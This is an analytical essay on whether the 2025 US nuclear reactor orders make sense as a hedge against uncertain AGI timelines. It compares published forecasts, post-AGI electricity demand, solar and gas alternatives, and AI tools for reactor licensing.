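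The administration that Buchanan advised asked for reactors to serve AI by 2035, at least five years after he expected AGI. Nobody there seems to have seen this as a contradiction. Perhaps they thought AI would still need the power, or perhaps the people who wrote the nuclear paragraph did not share his forecast. Either explanation could also apply to Trump's officials.

Biden's order also leaves out the term AGI, referring instead to "frontier AI" and powerful future systems. Buchanan was in that administration, and it still wrote a long order about building the most advanced AI without using the term. The term's absence from Trump's nuclear orders is therefore also weak evidence that the officials behind them didn't expect AGI. Government lawyers prefer terms that they can define, and an official who believed in AGI might well write "the AI race" to avoid an argument about definitions.

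### Were the orders ever about AGI?

If the orders were never about AGI, the conflict between building reactors and short timelines disappears, at least for the US government. Trump's nuclear program would be an energy and industrial policy that mentions AI because AI uses a lot of electricity and was widely discussed in 2025. The history is better evidence for this reading than the absence of the word "AGI" from the orders. The 2050 target, the licensing reform and the interest in small reactors all had supporters and official backing before Trump took office, and the main arguments for them were about climate, energy security and competition with Russia and China.

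The AI Now Institute argues that both the Biden and the Trump administrations made the government the "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI. It cites Klein's interview with Buchanan and an order Trump signed in January 2025 to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. This describes what policy does for the companies, and it can be true even if no official has an AGI forecast. An energy secretary who gives land and electricity to a company hoping to build AGI in 2027 helps that company even if he thinks AGI is decades away.

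AI Now also argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into large AI models and lets the industry put its own needs ahead of other public aims. If that is right, AGI may have shaped the orders even if no official believed in it. Companies raised money partly because investors thought AGI was close, and they spent it on data centers, which pushed up the forecasts of electricity demand that officials in Washington read. Nobody can say how much of the spending depended on hopes for AGI, because chatbots and coding tools were also attracting paying customers.

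Trump might well have ordered the target for 2050, the 18-month limit on licensing, the fuel program and the push for exports without an AI boom, since they all have other explanations. The Army wanted power that would survive a grid failure. Without the boom, Trump seems less likely to have reserved 20 tons of HALEU for private reactors on Energy Department sites, or to have told the department to start treating data centers as critical defense facilities.

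## Does new nuclear power make sense as a hedge against later AGI?

The orders can be explained without an AGI forecast, because Trump's officials had enough other reasons for them. But if an official did expect AGI around 2027 and still backed the reactors, the best defense would be that the reactors are a hedge, an investment that pays off if the official's main expectation turns out wrong.

### The case for hedging

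Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so energy policy has to work for a range of dates. If AGI arrives in 2027, new reactors will play no part in it. If it arrives in 2035 or 2045, the country will run AI until then on whatever plants it started in the 2020s. A large reactor typically takes about 13 years to come online, so officials who wait until 2032 to be sure that AGI is late would get their power around 2045.

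Ord makes a general version of this case in Forethought's essay, though he is writing about careers and policy, not power plants. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it went wrong and could double the pace of scientific progress, will arrive within five years. A project that takes five years, such as writing a book, therefore keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. Reactors take longer, so they lose more of theirs. Ord's median is 2038, so on his forecast a reactor that opens in 2036 has a slightly better than even chance of opening before transformative AI arrives.

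Ord also warns that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive does not entitle anyone to pick a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it won't erupt. Supporters of nuclear power may be similarly tempted to assume AGI will arrive in 2040 because that date suits them. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord said governments should hedge against early AI while also starting work that may take many years.

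Defenders of the orders can also argue that policies with long lead times should be judged by how useful they would be if AGI comes later, since they can matter only in that case. The orders were signed only 31 months before the end of 2027, too late for a licensing rule or a reactor order to change what happened by then. This reasoning is sound for choosing between two slow projects, such as a reactor and a long transmission line, since neither helps in 2027. It is not enough to justify building either one, because taxpayers, utilities and their customers pay for a reactor even if it comes too late.

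### A rule for deciding

The decision depends on the chance that AGI comes after the reactor starts running, called *p* here. Building makes sense if

*p* × (value if AGI comes later) + (1 − *p*) × (value if AGI comes first) > cost.

Suppose a reactor costs $10 billion and would be worth $15 billion if AGI came later. If its power were worthless once AGI existed, the probability *p* that AGI comes later would have to exceed two-thirds to justify building it. If the plant kept half its value, $7.5 billion, *p* would only have to exceed one-third. At *p* = 45 percent, the reactor's expected value is $6.75 billion in the first case and about $10.9 billion in the second. How much value it would keep depends on how much electricity an economy with AGI would use. If it kept all of it, the date of AGI wouldn't affect the decision to build, so the reactor wouldn't be a hedge.

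The dates to test are the ends of 2028, 2032 and 2036. A restarted reactor or a very small new one could deliver power by the end of 2028. For a small modular reactor that a company decided to build in May 2025, the end of 2032 is the optimistic date and the end of 2036 is the typical one.

### What forecasters expected in May 2025

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects forecasts that were available to officials around the time of the orders. Leaders of AI companies expected AGI within two to five years. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and 50 percent by 2031. 80,000 Hours considers the site's four tests for AGI too strict because they require general robotic skills, and too loose because an AI could pass them without being able to do most remote jobs.

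AI researchers expected AGI much later. In a 2023 survey, thousands of them estimated when machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people. The median answers were a 10 percent chance by 2027, 25 percent by the early 2030s and 50 percent by 2047. The same researchers gave only a 20 percent chance that AI would automate every *occupation* by 2079, which is hard to reconcile with their answer about tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, and Tamay Besiroglu also gave a late date, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that AGI was about three decades away.

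AGI by 2027 was therefore a minority view among forecasters in May 2025, though it was a common one among people running AI companies.

### What forecasters expect now

The 2026 forecasts disagree even more. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 28 percent chance that AI matching top experts would arrive during the current presidential term, 35 percent during the next term, 13 percent during the one after that, and 24 percent later. Terms end in January, so these odds apply almost exactly to reactors that open at the end of 2028, 2032 and 2036.

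The longest recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It asked about AI that is on sale, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of their tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

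The shortest forecasts are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). All the AI Futures Project forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The update responded to an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR thought perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI itself.

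Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI," which he defines as a system that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people typically can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he put the chance above 50 percent, with 65 as a provisional figure. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AGI with a broad range of human-level abilities within two to three years.

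| Forecast | What counts as AGI | After end of 2028 | After end of 2032 | After end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Does every task better or more cheaply than people | 87% | 75% | 67% |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | Four tests, including robotics | 68% | 45% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 72% | 37% | 24% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 96% | 90% | 84% |
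| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 42% | 22% | 14% |
| Legg, November 2026 | Typical human cognitive abilities | 30% | 15% | 10% |

The percentages are *p*, the chance that AGI comes after the reactor opens. Only Kokotajlo's row comes directly from published odds. The others assume a constant yearly chance of AGI between the published dates, and the Metaculus row assumes that its yearly chance of about 10 percent continues after 2031. The November rows are the roughest. They start from the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 (50 percent for the AI Futures Project, the middle of its range) and assume that the chance of no AGI then falls at the rate in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast.

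If a reactor keeps half its value after AGI, building it makes sense only if *p* exceeds one-third. A plant opening in 2028 meets that threshold under every forecast except Legg's. One opening in 2032 meets it under the two forecasts from 2025 or earlier, as well as under the panel's and, barely, Kokotajlo's. One opening in 2036 meets it only under the AI researchers' and the panel's forecasts. If the power is worthless after AGI, a 2036 plant breaks even under the researchers' forecast and is clearly worth building only under the panel's.

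Even these tests are too easy on the hedge, because under them a reactor that opens one month before AGI counts as a success. At the Metaculus rate of about 10 percent a year and a 5 percent annual discount rate, if AGI ended the plant's usefulness, the power it sold before then would be worth only about a third of the power sold over a full working life. A reactor worth $15 billion over its whole life would be worth about $5 billion on the day it opened. If timelines are short, the hedge therefore fails unless the power keeps much of its value after AGI, even if the reactor opens first.

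### A fair decision then, a harder one now

An official in May 2025 had reasonable grounds for hedging. Metaculus users gave a 45 percent chance that AGI would come after 2032, and the researchers gave 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's forecasters were also moving towards later dates at the time. Lifland's median had moved to 2035 by November 2025, and Kokotajlo's to the end of 2030 by January 2026, according to the project. By April they were moving back towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. As late as August, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report.

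There were already signs in 2025 that the slower forecasts were too slow. In 2022 the researchers had expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of spring 2025 against the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Their predictions for six months ahead tended to come true in six to 18 months. A careful official in 2025 might have moved the researchers' dates earlier, but the Metaculus forecast already reflected most of that adjustment.

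Someone deciding in December 2026 has worse odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the panel probably underestimated near-term progress. The panel also answered six months before METR's estimate for Anthropic.

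The November forecasts have weaknesses too. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and speeding up one company's research falls far short of outperforming experts at everything. Dwarkesh Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together in late November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation, which was three decades away in 2025, is now 2040, still after a reactor ordered today would open.

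An official who gave equal weight to the panel and the AI Futures Project would get a *p* of 69 percent for a reactor opening in 2028, 56 percent for 2032 and 49 percent for 2036. All three figures pass the one-third test, but only the 2028 figure passes the two-thirds test. On the typical schedules, a company that decides now to build a reactor would open it around 2037, even with faster licensing.

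A deliberate slowdown in AI development would strengthen the case for new reactors as a hedge. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes there won't be one, though they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a similar forecast with the same condition, including a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If governments slowed AI down for several years, AGI could arrive in the 2030s, when reactors begun now would be running. Anyone who thinks a pause is likely should use a higher *p* than these forecasts imply.

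### Most of the money comes later

The calculation so far assumes that someone commits the whole $10 billion at the start. In practice a reactor company spends most of its money during construction, and by then it will know more about when AGI is likely to arrive. Construction of the reactor that opens in 2036 begins around 2031. The Metaculus odds of early 2025 imply a 30 percent chance that AGI comes after that reactor opens. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, that chance rises to 54 percent under the same odds.

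The hedge is much more attractive if the government pays for designs, site permits, fuel supply and licensing work now, and decides whether to build later, when there is less uncertainty. If AGI has arrived by 2031, officials can cancel the plants, or go ahead if the power still looks valuable. Ord argues that waiting for certainty about AI leaves only blunt responses, but that objection is weaker here because preparation continues during the wait.

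Most of Trump's orders fit this description, since they set targets, changed licensing and tried to secure fuel. The June 2026 federal financing of parts for ten large reactors goes further by committing money early, although another AP1000 could use the parts if one project stopped.

### How large should the hedge be?

The size of a hedge should depend on how likely the scenario it covers is, and even someone who thinks late AGI is quite likely might find Trump's goal of adding 300 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050 too large.

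Suppose 300 GW would be the right amount if AGI were certain to come late. The first gigawatt would be worth twice its cost, and each one after it would be worth a little less, until the last was worth only its cost. Suppose also that every gigawatt would be worth half as much if AGI came first. The government should then stop building when the next gigawatt is no longer expected to repay its cost. Using the odds of AGI by 2036, that means about 275 GW on the panel's forecast, 140 GW on the early Metaculus forecast and 75 GW on the AI Futures Project's. If the reactors were worthless after AGI, the Metaculus odds would justify none. The inputs are invented, but the program shrinks a lot as timelines shorten, and most of the 300 GW would open after 2036, when AGI is more likely to have arrived.

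Technology companies, spending their own money, have chosen a much smaller hedge. Pendleton calls their nuclear deals a hedge and estimates that all the announced ones could supply about 13 GW by the mid-2030s. Their choice is only a rough guide for a government, because companies have less reason to plan for 2045 and can buy power from plants that others build.

A country that orders only two reactors as insurance may pay Vogtle's prices for both. Ten AP1000s would be enough to build as a series, and their combined output of about 11 GW would be well below 75 GW. The target of ten reactors under construction by 2030 is therefore easier to defend as a hedge than the 2050 target.

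### If the demand doesn't come

AGI might come late because AI disappoints, in which case companies might stop building data centers just as the reactors open. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of such a slump if AGI is late, and that the plant would then be worth $7 billion instead of $15 billion. The plant's average value if AGI is late falls to $11.8 billion, and the *p* needed to justify building it rises from 33 percent to 58 percent. The 2025 Metaculus forecast no longer justifies building a reactor that opens in 2032, but the AI researchers' forecast still does.

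Electricity companies have overestimated demand from computers before. Two weeks before Trump signed the orders, Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency and critic of nuclear power, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) that the US coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants, he said. He feared that AI would lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of overbuilding, with utilities passing part of the cost to households. The main credit-rating agencies had also warned in 2024 that other customers could end up paying for plants that data centers did not need.

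Lovins wrote that growth in demand from AI was hard to detect in national statistics, but that argument now looks weak. McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that computing equipment in US data centers will need 121 GW by 2030, and that growth until then is fairly certain because companies have already announced projects and secured grid connections. McKinsey expects a near-term power shortage and considers overbuilding unlikely. Unlike the fiber-optic cables of the dot-com boom, a power plant can serve other customers if data centers don't want its output. About 50 to 75 GW of coal and older gas capacity will probably close by 2030 and will need replacing.

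This reply is stronger for gas and solar than for reactors. McKinsey is confident about demand only until 2030, after which its scenarios diverge, and it doesn't expect small reactors to make much difference before the mid-2030s. By then other plants will have replaced the coal plants, and a new reactor will have to compete with them.

A reactor can also lose money even if it finds buyers. If an AP1000 needs $100 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs and the market pays $60 after an AI slump, the plant would fall about $350 million short each year on sales of about 8.7 million megawatt-hours. The electricity would still be useful, but somebody would have to cover the difference every year until the plant had paid off its debt. In states where regulators let a utility charge customers for its plants, households and ordinary businesses would cover most of it.

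Lovins proposes making data-center developers guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance, so that an insurer has to price the risk of default. Utilities have started asking for larger deposits and writing special tariffs for large customers. After American Electric Power introduced such a tariff in Ohio, large customers' requests for power fell from 30 GW to 5.64 GW. It seems many developers had been requesting electricity they were not prepared to pay for. McKinsey found that requests nationwide were nine times the demand it expects in 2030.

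Guarantees would protect households from most of the risk of a gas plant that pays for itself in 15 or 20 years, but a reactor works for 50 years or more. A 20-year contract like Google's with Constellation, signed for a new reactor that opened in 2036, would end in 2056. Somebody else would carry the risk for the remaining 30 years or more, and a large part of the cost could still be unpaid in 2056 if the owner spread its debt over the life of the plant.

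## Would AI still need new reactors after AGI arrives?

If AGI arrives soon, the case for building a reactor depends heavily on how much the reactor would be worth afterward. Some people who expect AGI soon think a reactor would keep nearly all its value, because AGI would start the largest growth in electricity demand in history. On this view, a reactor that opens in 2035 could be worth more with AGI than without it.

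### How AGI would use power

Suppose an AI could do one person's office job on a $30,000 chip that draws 2 kilowatts. Over a five-year life, the chip would cost about 70 cents an hour and its electricity another 20 cents, against perhaps $30 an hour for the worker. Companies would keep buying chips at those prices until they ran out of work for them or no more chips were available. Roughly 160 million people work in the United States, and matching them with one chip each would take 320 GW, slightly more than the 300 GW of nuclear capacity that Trump wants to add by 2050. Nobody knows how many chips an AGI would need to replace one worker, and the number could be ten or a tenth of one.

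Aschenbrenner expected the growth to begin even before this point. In *Situational Awareness* he extrapolated spending on AI training to a single cluster of about 100 GW by 2030, which would use more than a fifth of current US electricity production. He thought US production would have to grow by tens of percent within the decade. His cluster figure now looks too high. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts Stargate, the $500 billion data-center program of OpenAI and its partners, at a little over 9 GW by 2029 across all its American sites, and only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026.

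Robots and factories would need far more power than the data centers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes the fullest recent argument for this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since steering a machine from a distance is a remote job. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

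Binder then asks how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers. Binder took the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaced human labor with robots and chips, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy cannot grow this fast because new factories are useless without workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If the automated economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

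Binder expects the start to be slower, because few robots exist yet and power plants take a lot of capital. In this forecast, US electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. The country now generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. The 300 GW of reactors in the nuclear program to 2050 would add about 2,400, a little over half of the growth Binder expects in the first four years after AGI.

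### How firm the forecast is

Binder cautiously assumes no new technology, no superintelligence, and production methods designed around human workers. In response to several objections, he argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more of them. He also argues that slow adoption would delay the boom by a few years, and that regulation in one place would push the factories somewhere else.

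These replies are better evidence that rapid growth is possible than that it will happen. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) argues that readers can learn very little from Binder's analysis about how likely an industrial explosion is. Much also depends on the definition of AGI. Binder means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to it. Several forecasts of AGI by 2027 or 2028 use a less demanding definition, and an AI that met it might speed up research for years before it could run a steelworks. Few other people have done this kind of calculation. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for more engineering studies that assume capable AI, and cites Binder's work on energy as the only public example its writers could think of.

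Demand from data centers is easier to project because it already exists. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Their average use is lower. The table gives the yearly growth at which AI alone would need another 300 GW, first for the whole world and then for the United States, assuming it had half of the 2025 capacity.

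| AI capacity at the end of 2025 | Growth needed to add 300 GW by the end of 2040 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| World, 30 GW | 17% a year | 10% a year |
| United States, 15 GW | 23% a year | 13% a year |

These rates are far below recent ones. According to Epoch AI, the power needed to train leading models has been doubling every year, and the size of the largest single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If US capacity doubled yearly from 15 GW, it would add 300 GW by the spring of 2030, before any large new reactor could open. Growth that fast cannot last long, and it will have slowed a fair amount by the time the reactors arrive.

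Steadier growth would help new reactors less than it seems. At 13 percent a year, US data centers would add less than 7 GW of demand in 2035 and would not add 20 GW a year until about 2045. If new reactors began arriving in 2035, deliveries would have to average 20 GW a year to meet Trump's target. AI would eventually need that much power, but until about 2040 more than half of each year's new reactors would need other customers, as would nearly half of all those delivered from 2035 to 2044. By then, other plants will also be supplying the customers who needed power in the 2020s and early 2030s, probably on long contracts.

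### Efficiency

More efficient AI might do all this work with much less electricity. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware has been getting about 40 percent more efficient each year, though computation has grown faster. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, AI computation in the United States would have to reach about 95,000 times its level at the end of 2025 to use another 300 GW by 2050. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the threefold that Aschenbrenner gave. At Epoch AI's rate, the increase would take only seven or eight years. But the chip improvements and the budgets may not last.

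Better algorithms also reduce the need for power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed. So AGI itself might not require an enormous power supply. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments as well as the final training run.

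AI's electricity use after AGI depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. If the cost of AI work halves and customers ask for more than twice as much, electricity use goes up. That has been the pattern so far, and it is a reasonable guess for the first years after AGI, when AI would still be far cheaper than the people it competed with, but a worse guess later. If ten AI workers fit on one chip, matching the US workforce would take 32 GW, about as much as all the world's AI data centers could draw at the end of 2025, instead of 320 GW. Employers would then need to find ten times as much work for AI before the reactors had customers.

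Better algorithms reduce electricity use much less in heavy industry than in data centers. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Binder notes that the best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and that decades of engineering have barely changed this. The efficiency objection is therefore fairly weak against forecasts that include factories, though it is strong against those based only on data centers.

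### Would anyone choose reactors?

A huge demand for electricity could be met without new reactors. When Binder considers an economy that has given up fossil fuels and keeps today's production costs, he includes nuclear plants alongside solar panels and batteries, and expects output to double closer to every two years than every year. In the LessWrong post, he lets engineers improve the technology for decades and asks which power source could reproduce itself fastest. He finds that physics would allow solar, fossil fuel and nuclear plants to produce, within days or weeks, as much energy as it took to build them. But he sets nuclear fission aside because its plants are large and take a long time to build. He thinks fusion plants would probably be worse in this respect, and fusion is still speculative. His analysis therefore gives little support to the usual worry that fusion will make today's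 reactors obsolete, and solar is the more serious competitor.

Binder's minimal solar system uses panels that last one year instead of 25. With storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Allowing for the factories that make the panels and for transport delays, the system could double in weeks. It needs abundant robot labor and a type of solar cell that no company yet makes at scale, so it is little guide to the first few years after AGI. Forethought's July 2026 podcast interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, lists among its topics the general lesson that cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. A reactor that lasts 60 years is close to the opposite of that kind of infrastructure.

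The rule Binder uses for supply-chain delays also gives the cost of a slow build. Steel used in a reactor nine years before it opens could instead have gone into machines that made more steel. The cost of committing resources early therefore rises with the economy's growth rate and the length of the wait. The table assumes even spending throughout construction. A value of 2.7 means that, by the day the plant opens, the economy has given up 2.7 times the resources that went into it.

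| Construction time | Economy grows 3% a year | Doubles every two years | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year (a solar farm) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Two years (a reactor built mostly by robots) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Five years (an SMR, as planned) | 1.1 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| Nine years (a large reactor) | 1.1 | 6.9 | 82 |

At present growth rates, a long construction time hardly matters, so a country can sensibly spend a decade building a power station. If the economy doubled every two years, a large reactor would have to be almost six times as good a use of materials as a solar farm to be worth starting. If the economy doubled every year, no one would start one. Robots might shorten construction, but nobody has built a large reactor in two years, and robots would speed up solar farms too.

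Finishing a plant that is already under construction when AGI arrives is much easier to justify than starting a new one, because the money already spent can't be recovered either way. If a reactor is three-quarters built, the owner has to weigh only the last quarter of the spending against the value of all its power. The post-AGI argument therefore supports reactors started well before AGI but gives almost no support to those started afterwards.

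### The right moment to open

Electricity would probably be very expensive for some years after AGI. Binder expects physical goods to cost more at first, as investors compete for machinery and builders, and power supply would lag behind demand. At $200 per megawatt-hour, twice the price at which the Energy Department thought a new reactor could supply power, an AP1000 would sell $8.7 billion of electricity in five years. That would cover most of a $10 billion construction cost, not counting interest and running costs. A reactor that opened at the start of the boom could come close to paying for itself even if cheap solar power made it nearly worthless afterwards.

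New reactors would probably open too late to help much if AGI arrives in 2027. If the boom began at once and followed Binder's path, US electricity generation would double by the end of 2031 and quadruple by the end of 2033. An AP1000 that a utility decided on in May 2025 would open in 2033 at the earliest and more typically in 2038, when most of the period of high prices could be over. If AGI instead arrived in 2032, or arrived in 2027 but took five years to spread into factories, the first doubling would run from 2032 to 2036, and the reactor might open in the middle of it. The argument that AGI will need new reactors is therefore strongest for people who expect AGI in the early 2030s, or who expect it soon but think robots and factories will follow slowly. Many people hold the second view, and it is probably the most consistent reason for someone with a short timeline to support nuclear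 power.

Someone who expects a quick boom might still care how much electricity a country generates when it starts, since a country with more power plants would start ahead. If electricity supply doubled every four years, ten AP1000s would equal about six weeks of growth. The full 300 GW would equal about two and a half years of growth if it were already running, but Trump's schedule does not reach that total until 2050. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so at the same growth rate the United States would need more than four years to reach China's current output.

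Binder also points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's production. If that lead settles the contest, the winner of a 2027 race will have won before any new large reactor opens. The lead would grow more slowly in the first phase, when electricity generation takes four years to double and a two-year head start gives a country only about 1.4 times as much electricity as its rival. This leaves the rival some room to catch up, and leaves more for a country that had built plants earlier. But only plants that can be built quickly could make the difference by 2030.

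### Can AI build reactors faster?

AI might also strengthen the case for new reactors by making them quicker to design, license and build. The lead times that create the timing problem would then be out of date. Companies and agencies have made many announcements about this, but almost all the measured results concern documents.

In the best-described test, in early 2026, the Energy Department, two national laboratories, Microsoft and a startup called Everstar used Everstar's AI tool to turn a safety analysis written for the Department into part of an NRC license application. The tool produced 208 pages in one day, according to the Department of Energy (2026), which said a team of people would normally need four to six weeks. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) gives more detail. The document was one chapter, for a generic gas-cooled reactor, and the expert who reviewed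 it compared it to a "Revision 0", a first version that engineers then revise.

The tool also had trouble telling a safety limit, which the plant must never exceed, from an operating range, where the plant normally runs. The space between them is the safety margin, so confusing them in a license application is a serious mistake, though a later model or a checking program may well catch this kind of error. The Department planned to build a review tool next.

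In March 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia announced a joint program to offer AI tools for every stage from permitting to operation. Microsoft's *AI for nuclear energy* says that Aalo, which brought its test reactor to criticality on July 4, cut its permitting work by 92 percent and saves an estimated $80 million a year. Microsoft gives no baseline for either figure, and it is both selling the software and a customer for nuclear power. Guerra and Khlaaf worry about a related conflict of interest, in which technology companies could weaken the safety culture of the reactor firms they invest in to power their data centers.

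Other tools help people find information. NuScale says its new AI system cuts search times by up to 80 percent (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes an assistant that helps the operators of existing plants search their documents. It could make those plants run better, but it doesn't add new plants.

The NRC has begun using AI as well. Basia Sall, its chief data officer, said in June 2026 that the technology was shortening reviews. The saving is months, according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. AI's share of the savings is hard to separate from that of the other measures the agency credits. The NRC's *Licensing efficiencies* page lists 18 months for TerraPower's Wyoming permit against a planned 27, but also ten months against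 14 for Hermes 2, whose permits came in 2024.

Larger savings are still projections. Akshay Dave of Argonne National Laboratory and his colleagues studied more than 1,200 documents exchanged between the NRC and developers of advanced reactors, and found that 95 percent of the exchanges raised no issue that blocked the review. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) proposed letting AI agents handle these routine questions, and estimated that a review could take 15 months and cost $28 million. NuScale's licensing took seven years and cost $500 million. The comparison is a little generous, because going from seven years to 15 months would cut the time by more than 80 percent, while Dave's own summary claims a 65 percent cut. He adds that both industry and government would have to adopt the system.

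Even if it all worked and AI cut licensing time to zero, a typical AP1000 would open only 18 months sooner than under the limit in Trump's order, because the rest of the wait is construction. The gain might be larger for a new design like TerraPower's, whose engineers spent years preparing the application.

AI could save the most time in construction, but the evidence is also weakest there. Microsoft describes simulations that model a plant's construction, schedule and costs to find clashes before crews run into them. This is a sensible idea, since Vogtle's builders might have avoided many of their license amendments if they had started with a finished design. If such tools cut construction time by a quarter, they would save more than two years, about as much as the licensing reform. But no company has yet finished a power reactor using them, and no large reactor is under construction in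 the United States to try them on.

AGI could presumably speed up reactor projects much more than today's tools can, by finishing a design in weeks and directing robots on the site. Some steps would still take time, such as forging a pressure vessel, curing concrete and raising the reactor's power in stages. This help would also come only after AGI arrives, when the same engineers and robots could build solar farms instead.

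## What power did believers in short timelines choose, and did the nuclear push get in its way?

People who expect AGI within a few years have mostly chosen natural gas to power the data centers where they hope to develop it, often with generators on site. Their purchases can be better evidence of their beliefs than their speeches, because purchases cost money. But a purchase is evidence of a short timeline only if a buyer who expected AGI later would have chosen something else.

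### Gas first

Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by 2027 in *Situational Awareness*, and in a later chapter he argued that American natural gas could power even a 100 GW cluster. He estimated that this would take about 1,200 new wells in the shale fields around Pennsylvania. He thought the main obstacles were self-imposed, including the climate commitments of governments and technology companies. The hedge fund he founded after the essay has invested in on-site power, including shares in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that turn gas into electricity without burning it. The shares show that he expected demand for quick power to grow, but so did many people with much longer timelines.

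Elon Musk, who has repeatedly forecast AGI within a year or two, made the same choice. In 2024 his company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in four months. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that xAI avoided the wait for the grid by renting 16 MW gas turbines small enough to arrive by truck, along with 34 truck-mounted gas engines. By the end of 2025 it had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centers. When Tennessee was slow to issue permits, xAI built across the state line in Mississippi. It has since installed eight generators there that use converted aircraft engines, according to *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026), an overview of the American power shortage for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

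xAI has also ordered 1.9 GW of large turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan. A plant with turbines of that size takes about two years to build after they arrive, so even the company that moved fastest in 2024 was buying power for the end of the decade.

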